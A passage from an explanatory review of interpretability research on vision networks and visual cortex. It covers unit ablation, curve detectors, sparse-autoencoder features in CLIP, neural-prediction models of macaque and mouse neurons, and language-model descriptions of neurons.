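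Their results confirm those of Morcos and colleagues on overall accuracy. Removing a selective unit lowered overall accuracy less, but lowered accuracy more on the worst-affected class. This makes sense if a selective unit contributes to only a few classes. With 1,000 classes, losing 30 points on one class lowers the average by 0.03 points, while losing half a point on every class lowers it by 0.5. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where losing 30 points on one of the ten classes would lower the average by a noticeable 3 points. The negative correlation there probably reflects early units that respond to edges or colours and contribute to every class.

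The two papers also don't contradict each other because Morcos and colleagues, as they acknowledged, measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as beds. A bed detector isn't selective for a class, because the network has no class for beds and several kinds of room contain them. To test the connection with labels more directly, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would damage most, using only the unit's Network Dissection scores for about 1,200 concepts. On units from two networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Labels therefore give some information about what a unit is for, though the unit's selectivity for each class predicted the damage about as well.

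### Removing snow and adding doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from a VGG-16 that classifies scenes. They tested one class at a time, measuring how well the network separated, for example, ski resorts from a balanced mixture of other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on other images, so that the ranking wouldn't favor units that happened to matter for the test images.

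The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses.

| Units of the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

These 20 units are therefore nearly enough for the network to recognise ski resorts, and it can barely do so without them. The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

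This result depends less on the labels than it may seem. The researchers picked the units by how much damage removing them caused, and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains suit a ski resort well, but trees and houses would suit most outdoor scenes. The researchers also found that units important to many classes tended to fit their labels better than units important to one class or none.

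In a stronger test of labels from the same paper, the researchers chose the units by label first. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic pictures, in this case of churches. Its units act before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" may help to draw trees rather than detect them. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

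Forcing 20 door units to a high value added a door on a wall but did almost nothing in the sky or on a tree. The new door had a suitable size and style, and it appeared most readily where there was already a window. So these units contribute to drawing a door, but what the later layers draw also depends on the surroundings. If raising a unit in one place has no effect, the network may still use that unit.

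Removing the tree units left nearly half of the tree area in place, so other units must also draw trees. In a GAN that draws kitchens, the activity of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network also drew large windows when that unit was inactive.

### When removing a unit changes nothing

If two units do the same job, removing only one may have no effect. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" whenever the sum of units A and B is above 5, and each unit has a value of 8 for dogs. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 8, so the network still recognizes dogs. Someone who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither matters, yet removing both makes the network miss every dog.

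*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives such redundancy as a reason studies of single units can mislead. Removing several units together helps with this problem. Zhou and colleagues removed units from AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Because the procedure selects the most damaging units, it was bound to do more harm than random removal, but the size of the gap shows how much a class can depend on a small group of units.

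Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop such units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks could perform well without selectivity, and learning it sometimes made them perform worse. This doesn't contradict the results on bedrooms and ski resorts, because a network can rely on a unit even if it could have learned to perform well without it. Timing may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first rounds of training.

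### When the replacement does the damage

A large effect can also mislead, because it may have little to do with the information the unit carries. Later layers were trained on the activations that normally reach them. If zero is an unusual value for a unit, setting it to zero gives those layers an input unlike those in training, and they may fail for that reason alone.

In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) tested how much a network depends on the content of its registers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a list of activations called a token. Some transformers also have a few register tokens, which belong to no part of the image and which the network can use as working space. The researchers replaced the registers' activations in every layer after the first and measured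 how well a simple classifier could name objects from the network's output. The replacements were zeros, the average over many images, random noise with the same average and spread, and the registers of a different image.

| Registers replaced by | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unchanged) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Their average | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 62.0% |
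| Another image's registers | 67.8% | 62.0% |

DINOv3 works just as well with another image's registers, so it only needs them to hold plausible values. The test with zeros alone would make it seem to depend heavily on what the registers contain. The harmless replacements hardly changed DINOv3's patch tokens, which suggests that its registers hold much the same values for every image. Replacing a token with its average isn't always harmless. When the researchers did this to the token that summarises the image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, as it did with zeros.

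In the convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero, probably because of ReLU. If a unit is 0 at 90% of positions and 10 at the rest, zero is its most common value and its average, 1, never occurs. Neither replacement is right for every network. Using the unit's activations from another image is often safer because the unit really takes those values.

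A control should also change the network about as much as the removal it is compared with. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing the groups of units it had linked to concepts in transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random units. But random units may be barely active on the test images, so removing them changes the network less. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a whole block of the network with a meaningless disturbance of the same size. Both lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The result can also depend on what is measured, since removing one block lowered accuracy more than the disturbance did but lowered the probability of the correct class less.

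Random controls also vary a lot. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), removing 140 channels that seemed sensitive to a visual illusion reduced the illusion's measured effect by 43.8%. Removing random sets of 140 channels reduced it by an average of 4.7% across 500 sets, but the results for 95% of the sets ranged from a 21.4% increase to a 28.2% reduction. With only one random set for comparison, the paper could have greatly overstated or understated how much the chosen channels differ from random ones.

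### Ten neurons for curves

Ablating a unit shows little about what it responds to, and testing its label shows little about what the network does with it. The most thorough attempt to cover both is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studies ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. It reports that each neuron responds to curves of a particular orientation. The paper separates four claims: that curves themselves activate the neurons, that many kinds of curve do so, that the neurons have no important second function, and that together they cover every orientation. The first claim, which the paper calls "causality", is about what makes the neurons respond, not their effect on the rest of the network.

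Many of the photographs that most excite one of these neurons, number 379, show clocks. To test whether it is a clock detector, the researchers drew simple curves with different orientations and radii. Some of these drawings excited the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to photographs, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The drawings contain no clocks, wheels or fur, so the neuron can't be responding only to objects or textures that tend to come with curves. Corners made of two straight lines excited the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew as the corners became rounder, so the neurons don't respond equally to any shape that faces the right way. But barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the label "curve" predicts the response only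 roughly.

In the next test, the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron. As the photograph turned, that neuron's response gradually faded and the response of the neuron for the neighbouring orientation grew. This wouldn't happen if the ten neurons detected ten different things that happen to be curved, such as cup rims or eyebrows.

Neither test shows how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs, where its weaker responses could serve a second function. Neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases. Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 image patches from across the neuron's activation range, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and patches with no curve. The strongest responses came reliably from curves and the weaker ones from flatter or tilted curves. Values near zero before ReLU mostly came from straight lines, and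 the most negative ones from curves facing another way. If the neuron had also responded moderately to something else, such as car windows, this sorting would have revealed it.

Weak responses are far more common than strong ones, though, and many of them came from patches that Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 1,000 that occurs 0.1% of the time counts as much as an activation of 10 that occurs 10% of the time. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed much of the rest to faint curves that the labelling had missed, which became visible when they drew what the neuron was responding to in each patch. But they built those drawings from the features that feed the neuron, many of which are themselves lines and curves, so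 the drawings may make a curve look clearer than it is. The study also sorted patches for only one neuron, and the only judge was Cammarata, who co-wrote the study. The results make a common second function unlikely, but leave a good deal of weak activity without a firm explanation.

The weights are a different kind of evidence because they don't depend on any choice of images. Olah and colleagues looked at how the neurons in 3b connect to simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Each connection is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each position. Where the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron adds up small pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same positions. The pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation. If a neuron matched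 curves only by accident in ImageNet, there would be no reason to expect these weights. A second function of similar strength would need large weights of its own, and the researchers didn't find any, though many small weights remain unexplained.

Outgoing weights show whether the network uses the curve neurons. In the next layer, they lead mainly to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, which use the curves as one would expect. So the network doesn't compute curves and then ignore them. The weights don't show how much the final answer depends on the curves, since later layers may have other ways to recognise a round object.

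Finally, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a replacement for the network's curve detectors. The researchers set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how lines turn into short curves and short curves into longer ones. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations, though they handled colour and texture less well. A vague or incomplete account of the weights would probably not have produced a working detector. But two networks can give similar responses by different means, and the explanation was designed to account for drawn curves.

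### Curves the neurons had missed

The claim that the curve detectors cover every orientation was the weakest of the four. Cammarata and colleagues' plots show two large gaps and some smaller ones. They attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same early layers and tested their features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that had no dedicated neuron. The network represented those curves across combinations of neurons. One double curve neuron split mainly into three features: one for each of the two orientations and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained further SAEs with a stronger penalty on activations, the double feature became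 weaker and the two single ones stronger. This is consistent with the double feature being an artifact of the SAE, but it also means that the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

Gorton calls the work a very early report based on examples, and didn't test whether later layers use the new features. Still, the work changes how to interpret an ablation. Someone who switched off the ten known neurons and found that the network still recognised round objects might conclude that the network doesn't use curve features, when it could be using those spread across other neurons.

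### Interventions on vision transformers

Much of the recent work intervenes on SAE features of transformers. In these networks, attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, can make a feature active on one patch because of what is in another. For example, a feature may be active on a patch of sky because of a bird elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this in CLIP by adding patches back to an image in order of importance and measuring how well the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much better when patches were ranked by their estimated influence than when they were ranked by how active the feature was on them. Labelling a feature by the patches where it is most active can therefore give the wrong label.

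Evidence that networks use SAE features often comes from deleting them. The deletion has to happen inside the network, unlike in Filus and Pokuciński's test, where it affected only an added classifier. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy drops sharply when the most active features are set to zero or reversed. But these features make up most of the activation, so removing them is a large disturbance. A control disturbance of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the features' meaning.

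In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one feature to a high value on every patch and recorded how the probabilities CLIP gives to some 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score adds up the squares of these changes. The score is close to 1 if the feature moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. One of these made CLIP answer "dragon" whatever the picture showed. Most features had little effect or raised the probabilities of a wide range of words.

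Joseph and colleagues give several possible reasons for the weak results. The features may not matter to the output, they may work only together with others, the vocabulary may lack the right word, or later layers may be unable to handle such an unnaturally high value. A feature can also score well without having a clear meaning, for example if it promotes both "carrot" and "organization".

They also compared features with the layer's original neurons. A quarter of the features (about 12,000) could steer CLIP towards about 550 of the words, and a quarter of the neurons (192 of 768) could steer it towards about 50. The neurons reached more words per unit (0.26 against 0.05), although 12,000 features are also more likely to duplicate one another. Similar proportions of neurons and features were steerable, so the SAE's advantage here comes mostly from offering more directions.

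Steering is also imprecise. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) finds that interventions on vision SAEs usually move the chosen feature in the intended direction, but that a stronger push doesn't always produce a larger change.

Some of the most convincing evidence comes from interventions that improve the network. CLIP can mistake an object for a tiger if someone writes "tiger" across the photograph. Joseph and colleagues found features that respond to writing in images, suppressed them, and made CLIP better at resisting this trick than any earlier method had. Suppressing features can create unnatural activations, which can easily make a network worse but are much less likely to remove one specific mistake. The result supports both the features' label and the claim that CLIP was using them to read the misleading word.

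## What do comparisons with the brain show about a feature?

Many units in vision networks resemble neurons that physiologists had already found in the visual cortex. Klindt and colleagues give detectors for edges and for colour contrast as examples. But most comparisons with the brain don't show whether a feature means something. They test whether a whole layer of a network can predict the activity of neurons, rather than matching single units with single neurons, and a layer can predict this activity even if none of its units means anything.

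### How a model predicts a neuron's response

A neural-prediction model, also called a digital twin, is a network trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to images. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight of them on recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. The neurons were in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. The eight models differ only in the design of their image network, and each makes a prediction in three steps:

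1. The image network turns each frame of a video, 60 by 80 grey pixels, into 108 features.
2. A recurrent stage, which carries information from one frame to the next, combines the features of five frames into 512 numbers.
3. A readout for each neuron multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a function that keeps it positive. The result is the predicted response at the next moment.

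Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for a recorded response y and a prediction ŷ is

ŷ − y log ŷ.

If a neuron fires 3 times, predicting 3 gives a loss of −0.30, predicting 1 gives 1.00 and predicting 6 gives 0.62. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the recorded response.

The researchers then test the model on parts of the recordings they kept out of training. They correlate each neuron's predicted responses with its recorded ones, then average these correlations over all neurons to get the model's score. No model can reach 1, because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time it receives the same input. Experiments with monkeys often reduce this noise by showing each test image many times and averaging the responses.

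Some models of visual neurons learn little about vision from the neurons. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, modelled V1 and V4 in macaque monkeys. V4 is a middle stage of visual processing, where neurons respond to things like curves, textures and colours. For V4, they took a ResNet-50 already trained to name objects, kept its weights fixed and trained only a readout for each neuron. The predictions correlated above 0.4 with the averaged responses for 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of the V4 neurons. They excluded the rest, so their conclusions about V4 come from the half of the neurons that the model predicts well.

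### Good predictions from meaningless units

Suppose a neuron responds to stripes and ignores leaves. A network has two units, and both respond to a mixture of the two.

| Image shows | Unit A | Unit B | Average of A and B | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A readout that averages the two units predicts the neuron perfectly, even though unit A responds the same way to stripes and leaves. Testing the model on new images wouldn't reveal this, because the average also predicts the neuron's responses to those.

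The same holds for any number of units, because a readout can undo mixing just as a later layer can undo a rotation. If f is the list of a layer's responses, w the readout's weights and M any invertible matrix, then the mixed responses Mf give exactly the same prediction with the weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw, since

((M⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Mf) = w·f.

A layer of clear units and a layer of mixed ones can have the same prediction score. The score shows that the layer contains information about what drives the neurons, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. To learn about the units themselves, researchers need a comparison that depends on the original axes, such as soft matching.

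Prediction scores may not distinguish between kinds of network. Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, predicted the responses of monkey neurons from 23 networks, each trained on a different visual task. Networks trained to classify images predicted V4 best, but the choice of task mattered less for V1. Features that predict V1 well could therefore come from training on any of several tasks.

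### Eight models of the same mice

Lima and colleagues looked inside their models to see what features had emerged from predicting neurons alone. They treated each of the 108 outputs of the image network as a unit and showed it gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, with different orientations, stripe widths and contrasts. They measured orientation selectivity by

|Σ r(θ)e²ⁱᶿ| / Σ r(θ),

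where r(θ) is the unit's response to orientation θ minus its weakest response to any orientation. The formula treats each response as an arrow pointing at twice the angle of the stripes, so responses to perpendicular stripes cancel out. Suppose a unit's values are 3, 1, 0 and 1 for stripes at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The arrows for 45 and 135 degrees cancel, which leaves a length of 3 out of a total of 5, for a selectivity of 0.6. A unit that responds to only one orientation scores 1.

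Selectivity was typically around 0.3, and most units preferred broad stripes. Both results roughly match real neurons in mouse V1. The units also responded in an orderly way to changes in contrast. The models were not trained to have any of these properties.

This is weaker evidence for meaningful units than it seems. In most of the models, the 108 outputs are plain weighted sums that go straight into the weights of the recurrent stage, so those weights could undo any rotation. Little in the model therefore favors these axes over others, and random mixtures of the outputs might be just as selective. Random filters also respond more to some orientations than to others. Repeating the measurements on rotated outputs and on untrained networks would show how much of the tuning is specific to the trained units. A unit that responds neatly to gratings may still respond to unrelated things in natural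 videos.

The researchers also froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its features to sort gratings into eight ranges of orientation, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In similar tests, they measured how well the features could be used to detect a faint target and to tell which way a cloud of dots was moving, and guessing scores 0.5 on both.

| Image network | Prediction of neurons | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
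|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 61.4% | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.527 | 77.6% | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| ResNet | 0.484 | 61.5% | 0.868 | 0.515 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 62.0% | 0.820 | 0.505 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 54.8% | 0.880 | 0.514 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 60.1% | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 40.5% | 0.865 | 0.545 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 41.1% | 0.704 | 0.510 |

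Models that predicted neurons better tended to do better on the other tests, with correlations of 0.79 for orientation, 0.88 for contrast and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation is not significant with only eight models. But the two best models predicted neurons almost equally well and differed by 16 points in orientation accuracy. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because SqueezeNet's orientation accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across its three random starts. RegNet and AlexNet also had nearly equal prediction scores, and their orientation accuracy differed by almost 20 points.

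Two models can therefore predict the same neurons equally well while their features carry different information. Since the classifier also uses a weighted sum, a high score on the orientation test doesn't show that any single unit represents an orientation. The average selectivity of a model's units correlated only weakly (0.31) with its accuracy on that test.

### Shrinking a model until someone can read it

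Modeling the visual cortex with a network of millions of weights replaces one system that nobody understands with another. Cowley, Stan and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* by making the model much smaller. The paper appeared in Nature in 2026, but the figures below come mostly from the 2023 preprint.

The researchers recorded about 50 V4 neurons in each of 44 sessions with three monkeys, using about 78,000 images in total. Their large model passed each image through part of a pretrained ResNet-50, then through a group of smaller networks whose outputs it averaged. For the median neuron, it explained 60% of the variance that wasn't noise, compared with 45% for a weighted sum of ResNet-50's own features. The preprint describes the improvement over such networks as about 50%, but going from 45% to 60% is an improvement of 33%. That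 is closer to the "more than 30%" that Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports for the published paper.

To compress the model, the researchers had it predict each neuron's responses to 12 million photographs and trained a small five-layer network to copy the predictions. Training the small network directly on the recordings failed because there was too little data. They then removed the filters that contributed least, retrained the network, and repeated this until its performance had dropped by 5%. This produced a separate compact model for each neuron, with a median of 164 filters and about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large model. The compact models still explained 55% of the variance.

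The compact models had similar filters in their early layers. In almost all of them, the number of filters then fell sharply between the third and fourth layers, where each model combined the shared filters differently. Ten shared filters in each of the first three layers were enough to predict V4 neurons better than ResNet-50's features did. The early layers may be similar partly because all the compact models were copying a large model that begins with the same ResNet-50.

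One compact model responded most to a few small dots, though none of its filters looked like a dot. Cowley and colleagues removed filters to find out how it worked. Removing almost any single filter from the first three layers left the model sensitive to dot size, while removing one filter in the fourth layer made it respond equally to all sizes. They then removed third-layer filters cumulatively, always choosing the one that mattered least. They could remove more than 40 of the 54 before the model lost its preference for small dots.

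Four of the filters that mattered each respond to a different curved corner of a dot. For a small dot, their outputs land in nearly the same place and add up. Suppose each contributes 3 and only the part of a sum above 5 gets through. Four overlapping outputs make 12, so 7 gets through. The corners of a large dot are too far apart for the outputs to overlap, so each place gets only 3 and nothing gets through. Two other filters respond to large edges and reduce the total further. A very small dot produces too little activity for anything to get through.

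This account explains what the model computes in terms of its weights, and the removals support it. No single corner filter could be labelled "dot", so someone who tested the third layer one filter at a time would have missed how the model detects dots. But the monkey's brain may detect them differently, since two models can predict the same neuron by different means. The published abstract presents the mechanism as a testable hypothesis about the real circuit. It also reports strong compression for V1 and for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area involved in recognising objects.

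Even simpler models may work for V1. In *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*, Du reports small models that explain 70% of the variance in V1 responses. Two convolutional layers were enough in both mice and monkeys.

### Starting with features that have names

Another approach is to build a model only from computations that people already understand. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write such a model in code, without training any of its features. They then used a standard procedure to fit a weighted sum of the features to fMRI recordings, which measure activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The agent received only the resulting scores and revised its program over 600 rounds.

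The final program has 14 named kinds of computation, such as measuring how sharply a contour bends or whether shading suggests a pit or a ridge. On a second dataset not used in the search, its predictions correlated at 0.443 with activity in early visual areas, compared with 0.400 for the best earlier interpretable model. In later areas that help recognise objects, the figures were 0.317 and 0.256. A fresh agent that received only a 185-word summary rebuilt a model that scored 0.451 on the original data, compared with 0.488 for the full program.

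A model can predict brain activity reasonably well with features whose meaning is known from the start. The whole prediction still isn't easy to understand, because the 14 computations produce 9,996 features and each voxel has a weight for every one. The prediction also doesn't show that the brain computes these features, since a weighted sum of other features might predict the same activity.

### Taking the model's images back to the animal

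Researchers can also use a model to find images that should excite a neuron, then show them to the animal. Cowley and colleagues used compact models trained on earlier sessions to pick the most exciting images from 500,000 photographs, and to create synthetic ones by following the gradient. In later sessions, the photographs drew responses about 2.4 times as strong as those to randomly chosen images, and the synthetic images drew responses about 2.5 times as strong. The models had predicted that the synthetic images would do clearly better than the photographs, so they overestimated the responses to images unlike photographs.

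Anyone can check a feature visualization of an artificial unit by feeding it back into the network, but a visualization of a neuron comes from an approximation of that neuron. The approximation may not hold for such an unusual image, and the only way to find out is to record the neuron's response to it.

In a more demanding test, the researchers made barely visible changes to photographs, altering pixel values by an average of 4% of their range. Changes meant to excite the neurons raised their responses by 84% on average, and changes meant to suppress them lowered responses by 33%. Few changes this small would be expected to have such large effects, so the result is good evidence that the models had captured what the neurons respond to, at least for images close to ordinary photographs. It doesn't show that the models' internal features match anything in the brain.

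Willeke and colleagues, in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, also tested synthetic images in the V4 neurons they had modelled. The images drove the neurons more strongly than matched photographs did, though this test covered only 55 neurons. The researchers also sorted the synthetic images into groups, which looked like feature visualizations from artificial networks. This resemblance is weak evidence that the brain shares a network's features without further controls, because their model was built on a pretrained ResNet-50. One reviewer asked whether the network was "just re-stating what it already knows", and suggested repeating the analysis with other networks and with the ResNet before any fitting to neurons.

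### Describing neurons in words

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the methods for labelling artificial units to 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons from macaques. They used neural-prediction models to estimate each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs and selected the 15 with the highest predicted responses. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, captioned each of these in detail and then summarised what the captions had in common. For one V4 neuron, the summary described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye. The researchers did the same for the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted responses, but only for neurons active enough at rest for a drop in activity to show.

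To check a description, they had an image generator draw several pictures from it. They rotated, moved and resized each picture to get the strongest response from the model, because language models are poor at specifying position and angle. For comparison, they adjusted random photographs in the same way. A description passed if its best picture scored above the 95th percentile of the model's responses to photographs. A description of what suppresses the response passed if its picture scored below the 5th percentile.

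| Area and test | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The comparison with random photographs may be uneven, because the figure for the descriptions comes from the best of many attempts and the 8.8% for random photographs probably doesn't. A single random photograph has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, so the best of ten would exceed it for about 40% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At the 99th percentile, though, the best of ten would pass for only about 10% of neurons, far below the 84.4% for the descriptions. The descriptions clearly carry information about what excites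 the modelled neurons, even if the table exaggerates how much.

A description can also pass the test while being far too narrow. If a neuron responds to eyes, buttons and wheels, a good picture of an eye is enough for "eye" to pass, just as "dog" can score almost perfectly in CoSy for a unit that responds to all pets. Only the best picture counts, so the others may fail to excite the neuron. The test shows that a description can lead to an image that excites the neuron, but not that it predicts the neuron's responses in general.

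The check ran entirely inside the models, and no monkey saw any of these pictures. The V4 model consists of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50 with a readout for each neuron. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the language model, the image generator and the ResNet all learned from similar photographs, so their results may match because of features that matter less to the neuron. Random photographs rarely score as high in the same V4 model, so this overlap can't fully explain the high scores. But a description could fit the ResNet features in the readout better than it fits the neuron. The researchers call tests in live animals an essential next step.

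The V1 results offer some reassurance because physiologists already know what these neurons respond to. The descriptions are mostly about oriented edges, stripe spacing and contrast, as expected, although nobody had told the system to look for these.

Describing a neuron in words also loses information. The researchers calculated how similar the neurons were to each other, first from their predicted activity and then from their descriptions. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with an image network's representation of the photographs that excited each neuron most, the correlations were 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1.

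### Neurons with two preferences

The photographs that least excite a neuron matter because many neurons fire even at rest. A neuron might fire 20 times a second when the monkey looks at a grey screen, 50 times for smooth curves and 5 times for fine dots. Someone who sees only the images that excite it most would call it a curve detector and wrongly expect it to respond to dots as it does to a grey screen.

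Karantzas and colleagues looked for such neurons by sorting each modelled neuron's predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons responded strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. The others, about 70% of V1 neurons and 80% of V4 neurons, varied more gradually around a higher resting rate. There was no sharp boundary between the two groups, so the percentages depend on the chosen cutoff.

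For the second group, they used DreamSim, the similarity model behind the Machine Interpretability Score, to compare the ten photographs that excited each neuron least. These were about as similar to one another as the ten that excited it most, and the photographs within each set were more alike than random ones. The suppressing feature had no obvious relation to the exciting one, such as being the same pattern at right angles or with light and dark reversed.

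They then tried to predict the V4 model's response to other photographs using only each photograph's similarities to the neuron's most exciting and least exciting images. In the second group, these similarities explained 23% of the variance on average, compared with 4% when they replaced both images with random ones. Replacing either image alone also made the predictions worse. Both features therefore help explain the responses, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

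Most of this evidence also comes from models, but the researchers checked it in two ways. For each neuron in the second group, they took the test photograph that the model predicted would excite it least, and found that the recorded response was usually low. They also passed the V4 images to a second model with a different design, trained from scratch on the recordings, without the pretrained ResNet-50. The second model also placed the images at the extremes of the neurons' responses, so the images aren't just a product of the ResNet. The researchers found the same pattern in three visual areas of the mouse.

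The Interpretability Index, MILAN and Network Dissection rely on an artificial unit's strongest responses, so they would miss any features that suppress a neuron. The forced-choice test also shows participants the least exciting images, so those who answer by elimination may be using real knowledge of a suppressing feature. In an artificial network, researchers can look for suppressing features in a channel's values before ReLU.

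### Mixed neurons in the cortex

A neuron with an exciting and a suppressing feature still varies along one line, from one feature to the other. Other cortical neurons seem to be excited by several unrelated things, as polysemantic units are. Klindt and colleagues asked whether combinations of neurons are clearer than single ones in the brain as well. They applied K-means, their method for finding directions in artificial networks, to three sets of recordings:

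- 449 recording sites in the IT cortex of macaques, with 1,379 images of faces and objects
- 159 neurons in an area of the macaque IT cortex that specialises in faces, with 2,100 images of faces
- fMRI recordings from eight people, who each saw between 9,000 and 10,000 photographs

A program took the forced-choice test for single neurons and for the directions that K-means found. It was more accurate with the directions in both sets of monkey recordings and in the fMRI data from the one person tested. In the first set of recordings, some of the directions responded to faces, others to round objects or keyboard keys. Klindt and colleagues see this as a sign that the brain may use superposition. Higgins and colleagues, who published the recordings from the face area, had concluded that individual neurons there represent separate, interpretable properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues confirmed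 that single neurons partly match such properties, but found that the directions matched them better.

K-means has the same built-in advantage with brain recordings as with artificial networks, because it groups images that produce similar activity across all the neurons. Recordings are also noisy. A photograph may rank among a neuron's most exciting images partly because the neuron happened to fire more at that moment, which makes the top images look less alike. A direction combines many neurons, so much of this noise averages out. Noise could also help explain why directions found in one fMRI session, or in one person, transferred to another better than single voxels did.

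Neural-prediction models could help to separate the effects of noise from those of mixed features. A model gives the same response every time it receives the same image, so researchers could compare single modelled neurons with K-means directions without noise. If the directions were still much clearer than the neurons, noise couldn't be the reason. The comparison would be more convincing with models trained from scratch on the recordings, because a pretrained network could introduce mixed features of its own.

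## Does training on predicted brain responses make features more interpretable?

Researchers also use neural-prediction models to train other networks. In neural regularization, a network learns its usual task, such as naming objects, while a second objective pushes its internal responses towards brain responses or a model's predictions of them. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to things people can name, so a network trained to respond like those neurons might develop features that are easier to interpret. Several groups have found that this training makes networks more robust, meaning they make fewer mistakes on noisy or manipulated images. Far fewer have tested whether it makes features more interpretable, and the most direct test is a four-week course project.

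### Why researchers train on predictions

Predicted brain responses have two advantages over recorded activity as a training target. A neural-prediction model removes the noise in the recordings, and it can predict responses to images that no animal saw. The second advantage matters because animals can look at only a limited number of images, while networks often train on a million or more.

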